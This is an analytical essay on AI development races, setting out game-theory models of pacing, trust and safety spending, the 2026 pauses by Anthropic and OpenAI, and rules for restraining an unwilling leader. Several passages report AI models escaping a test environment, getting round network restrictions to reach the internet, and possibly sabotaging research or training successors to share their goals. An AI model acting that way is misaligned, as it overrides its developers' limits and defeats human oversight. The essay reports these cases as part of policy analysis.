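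Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and study how much trust two such companies need. This model differs from their later one on pacing. Each company advances at full speed until it stops for good. The danger comes only from pushing the most advanced technology further, so it ends once both companies have stopped. Each company also suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops.

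An indifferent leader need not be crazy, but it looks the same to its rivals. The result in the simplest version, where both companies would stop immediately if they trusted each other, depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other will ever stop:

- With low trust, both race until disaster strikes, which is then certain.
- With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects.
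- With high trust, two companies that are both willing to stop almost never race forever.

Better monitoring doesn't always help. If a company can quickly see that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to go first. At intermediate trust, faster detection can therefore make both companies wait, so that an early stop is no longer an equilibrium. When detection is faster still, an early stop becomes an equilibrium again, because the company that stops first is alone for only a short time.

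A company needs less trust in its rival if it can resume development than if it stops for good, because it can go back to racing if the rival doesn't cooperate. The leader in the earlier example needed only a 17% chance that the follower would join in, so it would try pacing even if it thought the follower was 80% likely to be indifferent.

Trust also doesn't make the outcome safe. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows steadily, and two companies with full trust and perfect information stop only when it reaches 0.8. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster before that point is 78%. The companies accept this because they weigh the danger only against their own profits.

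### Mixed motives inside a company

A company's chief executive, directors, investors and researchers each have something different to lose, so they rarely all agree. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where a governing party may pursue short-term policies to win the next election even if those policies harm the country later.

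Suppose a chief executive would be content with any successor, while the investors would lose everything. If the company gives their interests equal weight, its *q* is 50%, and it prefers pacing at hazards above 1.33. If the chief executive's interests count for 80% or more, it never prefers pacing. Investors who can veto a race would do so at a hazard as low as 0.5. An indifferent chief executive is therefore much less dangerous in a company where major training runs need other people's consent.

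The same rule can also keep a company racing, because one indifferent director can block a slowdown that needs everyone's consent. A company may also have several teams that can each start a dangerous project without asking the others. The least careful team then determines the risk, as the least careful company does in Polborn's model.

Managers may also care about the company's survival but not look far enough ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, patience matters when the danger grows during a race. In their example with a steadily growing hazard, a company that values profits a year away at 74% of today's treats the danger like a constant hazard of 0.9 and prefers pacing. A manager who would hate to see a catastrophe, but expects to leave before one happens, might value those profits at only 37%. By the same formulas, the danger then counts as a constant hazard of 0.33, which is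 below the cutoff of 0.5, so the manager prefers to race.

### A leader that may lose its place

Leads at the frontier have mostly lasted three months or less since 2024, so a leader has to think about losing its place, which usually makes it less willing to hold back. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to race or to pause the development of superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced. In their model, the winner takes everything, and luck plays some part in the outcome.

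With a lead of 0.3 and the middle setting for luck, the leader wins 82% of the time if both pause and 90% of the time if it races while the follower pauses. A gain of eight percentage points is not worth a 15% risk of losing everything, so the leader pauses too. According to the formulas, it would pause even if it kept up to 36% of the prize after a catastrophe. That is lower than the 80% in the earlier calculation, but in both cases the leader pauses only if it would lose enough from a loss of control.

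If the two developers are level, racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to 68%. The leader then pauses only if a catastrophe would make it lose the prize and suffer a further loss worth 76% of the prize. If it would lose only its profits, it races. If the whole prize would survive a catastrophe, the leader races however large or small its lead, because racing raises its chance of winning and it has nothing to lose.

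The follower is even harder to persuade to pause. When it trails by 0.3, racing raises its chance of winning from 18% to 32%, and it will pause alongside the leader only if a catastrophe is almost twice as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues use the name "Subversion" for the case where a worried leader pauses and the follower races.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also suggests, more weakly, that a race can push players into unsafe choices even if they are not drawn to risk. Coordination can therefore fail even when the leader cares about human control, though it can also succeed when the leader does not.

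A leader that does not care about human control can also want an agreement to pace because it fears losing first place. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies have the same top speed, so a leader that races cannot fall behind. If the follower could instead advance 1.5 times as fast, a mutual race would be worth 0.4 to a leader indifferent to control, the same as mutual pacing. If the follower were faster still, the leader would prefer mutual pacing because an agreement would protect its lead.

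The follower would have to give up a race that it expects to win. A follower moving at 1.5 times the leader's speed would do so only if it believed the hazard was above 1.5 per period, or 15% a year. A truce with an indifferent leader is therefore possible, but only if the follower is both faster than the leader and much more worried.

### Safety work that customers want

Some safety work pays for itself because customers want it, so even a leader that does not care about human control will do it. Polborn assumes instead that every restraint makes a product weaker. Without that assumption, the leader in Polborn's account would loosen its restraints only until the product stopped improving.

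In a modified version of the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the first 0.2 of safety slightly improves the product without slowing development, and any further safety slows development as before. The lead is again 0.3 and the enmity 0.5. An indifferent leader now chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0, which lowers the chance of disaster from 100% to 80%. If only the follower is indifferent, it also chooses 0.2, and the leader can raise its own level from 0.3 to 0.5. If both companies care about human control, the safety level stays at 0.6.

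Useful safety work helps most when the careless company is behind. When the leader is indifferent, the result depends on how much of the danger customers notice and will pay to avoid. Customers notice when a model misunderstands an instruction or invents a fact, but they cannot tell when a model behaves well only because it is not yet strong enough to resist its developers. Testing for this takes slow, expensive research, and an indifferent leader cannot charge more for a model that passes.

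## Should the other developers hold back if the leader will not?

If the leading company refuses to slow down, its competitors still have to decide how fast to develop AI. They can hold back alone, hold back together, race to overtake the leader, or join forces. The best choice depends largely on whether only the most advanced AI is dangerous or every company's AI adds to the danger.

### Whose AI is dangerous

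In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the hazard depends only on the most advanced AI, so a follower doesn't reduce it by slowing down behind a racing leader. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.9, the follower's business is worth 0.345 times its current profit if it races too. By the same formulas, it is worth 0.256 times its current profit, about a quarter less, if the follower advances only as fast as safety does. Even in the equilibrium where both companies end up pacing, a company that is behind races until it catches up.

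In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any company. If three companies move at the same speed, each contributes a third of the hazard, so a follower that slows down removes most of its third whatever the leader does.

These models fit different dangers. If the first AI to escape control would take over the world before any other could affect the outcome, the risk depends only on the leader's AI. But if any AI above a certain level might escape, the risk of disaster grows with each company that reaches that level. The break-in at Hugging Face is weak evidence for the second view, because it happened before GPT-6 Astra put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on Epoch AI's index. However, an unreleased OpenAI model was involved, and it may have been ahead of anything OpenAI's rivals had.

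Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, gives an example with two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the risk of extinction is 50%, and if the other does, it is 60%. If the other country is going to rush anyway, this is a strong argument for building it first. But Carlsmith adds that your rush could add risk if the two efforts might fail for different reasons. Suppose both countries build it, their failures are independent, and either failure would kill everyone. The risk is then 80%, so your country would do better to stay out and face the 60% risk.

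### Holding back alone

Gan calculates what happens when one of three racing companies cuts its research share and the others respond as they like. If no company holds back, the research share is 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three made the same cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
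| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, one company achieves 27 to 30% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Most of this comes from its own AI. If the company cut its share to 0.06% while its rivals stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 61%. The rivals' slowdown lowers it further, to 57%.

Rivals can also respond by speeding up. When one company slows down, the others become more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to slow down too. But a head start improves a company's chances most when they are near 50%, and the rivals' chances have just moved closer to that point. Gan finds that with three companies, if one slows down slightly, the others do the same only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a company's business. If it is worth less, they speed up. With four companies,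 the threshold is eight times the rest of the business. In Gan's main example, the prize is exactly at the threshold, so rivals barely react.

A leader that does not care about human control would not slow down at all. A follower that holds back can then reduce the risk only by making its own AI less dangerous and by influencing whether other followers hold back.

Some reasons for holding back alone do not depend on how rivals respond. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a company slows down but stays in front, from "dropping out of the race", where it accepts that it will fall behind. A company might drop out because it finds it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if another company would do so anyway. It might also want to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. And it could put more of its resources into safety research that others can use.

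Carlsmith replies that the companies still in the race would pose the same risks as before, though published safety research could help somewhat. An indifferent leader would have little reason to use that research unless it also improved the product.

### Holding back together

Gan does not consider followers who cooperate against a leader that ignores the danger, but the model's formulas can be applied to that case. Such a leader would put 95% of its computing power into capability research, all but the 5% that the model reserves for safety. The other two companies, which fear a catastrophe, can either race by putting 50% of their computing power into capability research or cut that share to 3.1%, which is close to their best joint choice.

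The last row assumes that the two followers merge, keep both existing businesses and run one research program instead of two. The merged company would choose a research share of about 17%. The values are relative to what each follower can expect if both race.

| What the followers do | Chance of catastrophe | Value to each follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 77% | 100 |
| One holds back and one races | 69% | 89 for the restrained one, 159 for the other |
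| Both hold back | 56% | 136 |
| They merge | 58% | 141 |

Two followers can therefore gain by holding back together even though the leader never slows down. Each one's chance of winning the prize falls from 30% to 14%, but they still gain because all three companies are more likely to survive.

The two followers are now in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Each would get 159 by racing while the other held back, and 89 by holding back while the other raced. They would need to check on each other, just as all three would under a common rule. A merger would remove that problem, because they would no longer be separate companies. But it could make matters worse if the merged company used the combined chips to race faster, and competition authorities might block it.

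Holding back together also raises the leader's chance of winning from 39% to 72%. The calculation treats a win by the leader as an ordinary commercial loss for the followers, but if the leader wants power for itself, its victory could be a disaster for everyone else.

No agreement among the followers can make this race safe. Even if both stopped entirely, the leader's AI would still pose a 43% chance of catastrophe. If only the most advanced AI is dangerous, their restraint would not reduce the risk at all while the leader stayed ahead.

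### Racing to overtake

The argument for overtaking an indifferent leader is that someone else would then decide how carefully to build the most advanced AI. In the earlier extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is certain if the leader is indifferent, but the chance falls to 70% if a careful company leads by 0.3 and to 50% if it leads by 0.5.

If a careful company takes the lead, it can slow down only until the company it passed overtakes it again, and recent leads have been short. It may also have had to cut its own safety work to catch up.

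*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) presents the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than the American lead over China, let alone one company's lead over another. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

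### The argument for a careful developer in front

OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that a company that cares about safety needs to be at the frontier to influence how AI develops. OpenAI's 2018 Charter said that policy and safety work alone would not be enough and that the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities.

Amodei (2026) makes Anthropic's version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices work and rivals come under pressure to copy them, rather than a race to build safe AI before anyone else can build unsafe AI. When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. He writes that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

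Restraint by the other developers could affect even a leader that does not care about human control, since it still needs engineers and customers. But the leader would then adopt only the safety practices that those people notice and insist on.

Critics object that a careful developer is also one more competitor. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the charge that Anthropic's strategy has led others to race toward superintelligence. Musk helped found OpenAI to counter Google, and people who left OpenAI then founded Anthropic, so each effort added a competitor. In Gan's model, a third racing company makes a catastrophe much more likely. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

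Amodei partly accepts the point. He writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the approach still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. That weakens the case for leading but still supports being close enough for others to pay attention.

Carlsmith's figures can illustrate how much acceleration would cancel the benefit of a more careful company joining the race. Suppose a careless company will build superintelligence with a 60% risk of extinction. A careful company, whose superintelligence would carry a 50% risk, then enters the race with an even chance of winning. If only the winner's AI matters, the average risk falls to 55%. But if the competition makes both companies hurry, and this raises the risk by more than five percentage points whichever company wins, the careful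 company's entry increases the overall risk of extinction.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute:

- **Whether rivals copy safety practices.** OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators days after Anthropic did, but then gave them less access.
- **Whether rivals speed up.** Evidence that they brought forward models or bought more chips in response to Anthropic's releases would support the critics.
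- **Whether the careful company spends its lead on safety.** If it never slows down when it is in front, being there has made little difference to the pace of the race.
- **Where its people and money would otherwise have gone.** If most of Anthropic's researchers would have built equally powerful models at OpenAI or Google, Anthropic added less to the race than it seems.

Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy. But nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, so the record alone is not enough to tell whether the strategy works.

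### What the companies have promised

In its Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise doesn't apply to a leader that is indifferent to safety. Even with a careful leader, OpenAI would have to admit that a direct rival was both trustworthy and about to win.

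The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

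The case for this clause is strongest when a second unsafe system adds little to the danger of the first. If every company's AI adds to the danger, lowering the requirements makes things worse. The condition about overall risk should then prevent OpenAI from using the clause, but OpenAI judges whether the condition is met.

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to delay models that might cause a catastrophe if it could not make them safe enough. It now promises to hold back such models only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which takes the wording from Axios. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that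 promises to act alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The post accepts Kaplan's reasoning but points out that the company removed the one line that could have stopped a release.

Anthropic's new policy commits it to give up a lead, but not to stop competing. If Anthropic were behind a leader that did not care about human control, the policy would not require it to hold back at all.

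The clauses on unsafe or faster rivals may still help deter a leader from racing if it fears a catastrophe, because it can expect the others to race too. An indifferent leader has no such fear, so the clauses only free the developers behind it to speed up.

In a later statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than do so in a way that gives up humanity's control. This commitment makes no exception for rivals, so taken literally, it would require OpenAI to hold back even if another company were about to build superintelligence. But the statement does not define when control would be lost or who would decide.

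### Who held back in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back several times in 2026 without an agreement that their rivals would do the same.

| When | Company | What it delayed or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its most advanced models |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
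| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model |

Anthropic's delay of Mythos is the clearest case of a company giving up a lead. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April onward, according to Fortune (2026).

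OpenAI slowed its AI training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

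On September 20, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. When training resumed on October 1, OpenAI had cut the models off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

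OpenAI also put off GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety criteria. It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). That was a matter of weeks after the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic's latest delay is to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had moved it from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

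However, the delay may do little to slow dangerous AI. Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research in the meantime, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two or three days later as a result, which the group considers a slight underestimate.

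Another of Anthropic's new rules could have more effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model to make future models more capable. If Anthropic followed this rule throughout the takeoff period, Lifland's group expects it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

### Whether rivals followed or gained

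No other company is known to have matched any of these pauses. In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might seek a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), but no joint pause followed. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's November announcement within hours by proposing limits on superintelligence, but it did not announce a delay of its own.

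Google kept releasing models. It released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a news story hostile to Amodei's plan. But Google must have begun work on those models well before then, so their release doesn't show that it sped up in response.

The companies that paused have not visibly fallen behind. In late November, Anthropic still led Artificial Analysis' index and was level with OpenAI on Epoch AI's. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. The effect of Anthropic's pretraining delay will not show until the postponed model would have come out.

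These pauses are much smaller than the restraint in Gan's model, where the slow pace adds more than four years, so we can't infer from them whether rivals would slow down or speed up if one company really dropped back. Both companies were also at or near the front and kept selling new models. Neither has had to decide whether to hold back while far behind a leader that would not.

Outsiders also have little way to confirm the latest delay. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The blog still argues that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already described the delay to investors in its share sale prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

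## What could bring an unwilling leader into line?

A developer that refuses to slow down may respond to evidence, money or a share of power, depending on why it refuses. A developer that would be content for AI to take over may respond only to limits that others enforce. But none of the main AI laws in force at the end of 2026 limits how fast a company may develop AI.

### What would change each developer's mind

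In the earlier payoff example, all four unconcerned developers would rather be the only company to cut safety than have both companies show restraint. The next table shows what would reverse that preference. Winning the race is worth 10 to the risk-taker and 5 to each of the others, and the penalties use the same scale.

| Developer | Chance of losing control it sees now | Chance that would change its choice | Fine for cutting safety that would change it | Damages that would change it, if due only after a loss of control |
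|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 10% | 40% | 1.5 | 15 |
| Risk-taker | 60% | 70% | 1 | 1.7 |
| Succession supporter | 60% | None | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeker | 60% | 80% | 1 | 1.7 |

Evidence of danger is the natural way to persuade a doubter. A risk-taker already believes in the danger, so new evidence is less likely to surprise it. The succession supporter would not be persuaded by any probability of losing control, because it values losing control at 4 and mutual restraint at 3. It would need evidence about the successor instead. It would prefer restraint if it came to think that an uncontrolled AI would be worth less than about 1.7, perhaps because the AI would not be conscious.

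Liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it, is suited to deterring the risk-taker, who expects to have to pay. The doubter expects to pay only one time in ten, so the damages needed to deter it would be three times what it gains by winning, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. After a permanent loss of control, there might also be no court left to enforce payment. Liability can therefore work only through smaller accidents that people survive, or through a charge that companies pay in advance, such as compulsory insurance. An insurer that took the danger seriously would charge the doubter for the risk even if the doubter did not believe in it.

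Paying a risk-taker to hold back works like a fine, and in this example the payment would have to be worth more than 1. Money is less reliable with a succession supporter who thinks the future of the universe is at stake, or a power-seeker who expects to rule, because either might accept any fine rather than hold back.

A guarantee of shared power could make mutual restraint more attractive to a power-seeker who mainly wants to keep a rival from taking control. Rivals could, for example, let each other search their models for hidden loyalties and veto the use of the most powerful systems. But a power-seeker who wants to rule alone would gain nothing from it, and it would not address the doubter's or the risk-taker's reasons for racing.

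### Making safety cheaper

Even an indifferent leader may adopt a safety method if it gives up almost nothing by doing so. In an earlier example, the leader gave up 2% of the prize to reach a safety level of 0.6, which was worthwhile if a disaster would take away more than about 3% of the prize. If another company published a method that halved the leader's loss, adopting it would be worthwhile even if a disaster would take away only 1.7%. Sharing methods therefore helps with any leader that has at least a little to lose in a disaster.

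A government or a chip supplier could also change the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety. They assume that

performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)^β

odds of no disaster = *A* × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

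*A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of work are. α and β measure how much each benefits from more computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as AI gets stronger. When companies are identical, cheaper computing power makes them safer only if α is greater than θ × β.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a company has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 4 to 1. Its computing power then doubles, and it divides the new chips the same way as the old ones.

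| How fast safety gets harder (θ) | Odds of no disaster | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |

If safety gets harder quickly enough, a tax on chips makes the race safer and a general subsidy makes it more dangerous.

Subsidizing a single company can make disaster as unlikely as one likes if the subsidy is large enough, because the other companies can no longer compete and the subsidized one can be careful without falling behind. But a small subsidy can increase the danger by making the others cut safety to keep up.

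Jensen and colleagues compare two companies that are identical except that one considers a disaster twice as bad as the other does. In many of the cases they try, giving subsidized computing power to the less worried company is safer than giving it to the more worried one. The less worried company is more likely to cut safety under pressure, so a comfortable lead improves its behavior more. The more worried company will not cut safety as much to catch up.

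They reach the opposite conclusion when the companies disagree strongly about how easy safety is and only the winner can cause a disaster. It is then better to help the company that thinks safety is hard. A company that considers safety trivial would spend little on it even with a large lead. (These results come from solving the model for many combinations of numbers, so they are patterns rather than proofs.)

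Neither result supports subsidizing an indifferent leader, because every company in the model loses the prize in a disaster. A company that kept the prize anyway would gain nothing from safety, and by the model's formulas it would spend the whole subsidy on performance. Giving the discount only to companies that reach an agreed level of safety would avoid this problem. Jensen and colleagues suggest such contracts as a topic for later research.

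### Sharing the winner's gains

In the earlier windfall clause example, a pledge to give away half of any enormous profit from AI raised the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 0.96. Under Bova and colleagues' formulas, a pledge of 53% would raise it to 1.

Both companies gain from that pledge if they value a donated dollar at 60 cents. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.79, because it gives up part of the prize but no longer risks losing everything. The follower's rises from 0.3 to 0.55. The leader would refuse only if it valued a donated dollar at less than about 38 cents.

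A company might still hope that the others will sign while it keeps its own profits. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no company gives up profits while a rival keeps all of its own.

They also find that the more dangerous the race, the more companies gain by joining the pledge. Suppose companies consider pledging to give away the whole windfall before any of them knows who is ahead. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, two companies would agree if they valued a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. Five companies would agree at 33 cents or more, because their race would otherwise be much more likely to end in disaster. Once the companies learn who is ahead, the leader would like a smaller pledge, but it usually still prefers the original to none.

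All of this assumes that a disaster is worth zero to every company. If the leader does not care about human control, the model values winning at 1 for it without the clause and 0.79 with it, so it will not sign. A company that sees no risk makes the same calculation. If the clause needs every signature, one refusal blocks it.

Bova and colleagues note that the prize could be market share or economic power instead of money. A power-seeker would have to pledge some of that power in advance, and the others would have to believe it could not take the power back after winning.

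### Pressure from people the company needs

A leader that does not care about human control still needs engineers, customers, investors and chips. Engineers are probably the hardest to replace currently. If the best ones refuse to work for a company that dismisses safety, even a leader who doubts the risk or wants AI to succeed humans has a reason to spend money on safety. This pressure weakens as AI takes over more of the research, so engineers will likely have the least influence when the danger is greatest.

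Customers mostly react to failures they notice. A large fund that owns shares in every leading company has a broader interest, because it gains little when one of them beats another and would lose everything in a catastrophe at any of them. Its interests are therefore close to those of the group in Gan's model of the race, where the three companies together prefer a much slower pace than any of them chooses alone. But a founder with a majority of the votes can ignore such a fund.

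Jensen and colleagues point out that a supplier with market power can influence how safely its customers behave. A chipmaker could charge a reckless company more or refuse to sell to it, which would slow even a leader that nobody can persuade. But a chipmaker sells more chips when everyone is racing, so a government may have to order it to hold back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that politicians from both American parties pushed for tighter limits on chip exports that month. Those limits are directed at China, so they would not restrain an American leader.

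### Four rules for pacing development

A binding rule does not need the leader's agreement. The AI Futures Project has proposed four rules that the US government could impose on the country's frontier developers.

| Rule | What it limits | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Stockpile data for later training, make existing models cheaper to run |
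| Compute minimums | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Get training data back from customers, mix capability research into safety research |
| Older models for research | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Pass off AI research as other work, misuse exemptions for safety research |
| Risk ceiling | The company may cause at most, say, a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe a month | Persuade or pressure the assessors |

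The AI Futures Project suggests starting with whatever is easiest to enforce. A pause would need almost no preparation, and it could give the government time to set up compute minimums or the rule on older models. The risk ceiling would come last because it needs skilled assessors, who would have to work inside every company and predict its risk for the months ahead.

The compute minimums would leave at most 5% of computing power for capability research. The safety minimum could start at around 5%, so that little would be lost if companies misused it, and rise to 25% once auditors knew how to apply it. The government would also measure the capabilities of the companies' models and tighten the minimums if progress was still too fast.

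The nine-month rule slows the process by which each model helps build the next. It also delays the point when an AI becomes able to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The rule has the most effect when AI improves quickly, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the newest. A doubter who expects slow progress might accept the rule because they would expect it to change little. But auditors would have to judge whether an AI is doing AI research, which is difficult when much of that research is ordinary programming.

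The AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the best of the four if it is done well. It slows a company only when the company is dangerous. Unlike a simple pause, it also rewards other precautions, such as choosing a design that is ten times less efficient but easier to supervise, or withdrawing a model that the company has caught misbehaving.

A ceiling of 1% a month still allows an extremely high risk by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The AI Futures Project thinks even 1% is hard to achieve while AI is improving so fast.

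### How much each rule would achieve

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan compares six rules based on these proposals. Gan uses the familiar scenario in which a full-speed takeoff lasting 18 months carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each rule may delay any stage of AI development by at most a year, roughly the time a foreign rival would need to catch up. The last column shows the results if safety research produces knowledge only a quarter as fast as Gan assumes.

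| Rule | Chance of catastrophe | With weak safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Compute minimums | 16% | 60% |
| One-year pause, freed computing power goes to safety | 20% | 54% |
| Safety minimum taken from customers' share only | 46% | 68% |
| One-year pause, all computing power goes to customers | 63% | 69% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | Over 99% |
| Older models for research | 68% | 87% |

The compute minimums do well because they slow development and support safety research from the start. A pause that gives all computing power to customers also provides more time, but the company learns only half as fast as usual during the pause.

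Most of the delay from the two rules at the bottom comes late, when the AI is already dangerous. At full speed, a company would not reach Gan's risk ceiling until month 13, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. In this comparison, the company continues at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power into safety. As a result, it spends many months close to the maximum permitted risk.

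A company can comply with the same ceiling much more safely by preparing early. In Gan's example, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year before it develops anything stronger. By then it has four times as many chips, so it can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. Its chance of catastrophe is 2%, compared with 65% for a company that waits for the ceiling to stop it.

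This makes the ceiling a poor rule for an indifferent leader, which has no reason to prepare early. The AI Futures Project likes the ceiling partly because it leaves companies free to find the safest way forward, but that freedom helps only if the company wants to find it. Compute minimums rely less on the company's goodwill, but they don't remove the problem, because Gan assumes that the company obeys the rule and does real safety research. An indifferent leader could give its 25% to its weakest researchers and publish whatever they produced. If their work were a quarter as useful, the minimums would lower the risk only from 75% to 60%.

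Under compute minimums, the government knows how long development will take but not how dangerous it will be. A risk ceiling limits the danger at any moment but can delay development far longer than planned. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the ceiling would delay some stages by 25 months, or by 52 months if research were a quarter as productive.

A government might want to promise both a ceiling and a maximum delay of one year. Gan calculates that it cannot keep both promises under any rule if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. Spending the first year on safety is enough to keep both if the research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between those values, it is unknown whether any rule would work.

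In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether the extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers, and spending more of it early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers lose services worth about two months of the takeoff period, but no new model is delayed. An unwilling leader may resist this rule less than the others because it does not threaten the company's lead.

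Customers lose less when computing power is taken from research if they would gain little from an earlier end to the takeoff period. In Gan's main scenario, the threshold is 63.5% of computing power. If customers would receive less than that after the takeoff period, because chips built for training are not well suited to serving them, research should contribute too.

### What the law can require at the end of 2026

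The European Union has the strongest powers of any Western government over the leading models. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, whose 2026 revenue is forecast at $53 billion, the maximum fine would be about $1.6 billion.

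A fine that size could matter to a risk-taker. But the Commission's powers concern models on the European market, and it is less clear how far they extend to a model that a company uses only for its own research. Automated AI research would be done with models of that kind.

California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who warn of catastrophic danger. Such dangers include mass harm from a model that evades its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets similar duties and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

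California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $53 billion takes in about every ten minutes. The law makes it harder to lie about safety, but a developer that does not care about human control can write an undemanding safety framework and follow it fully. Neither state's law limits the speed of development, nor does the EU's.

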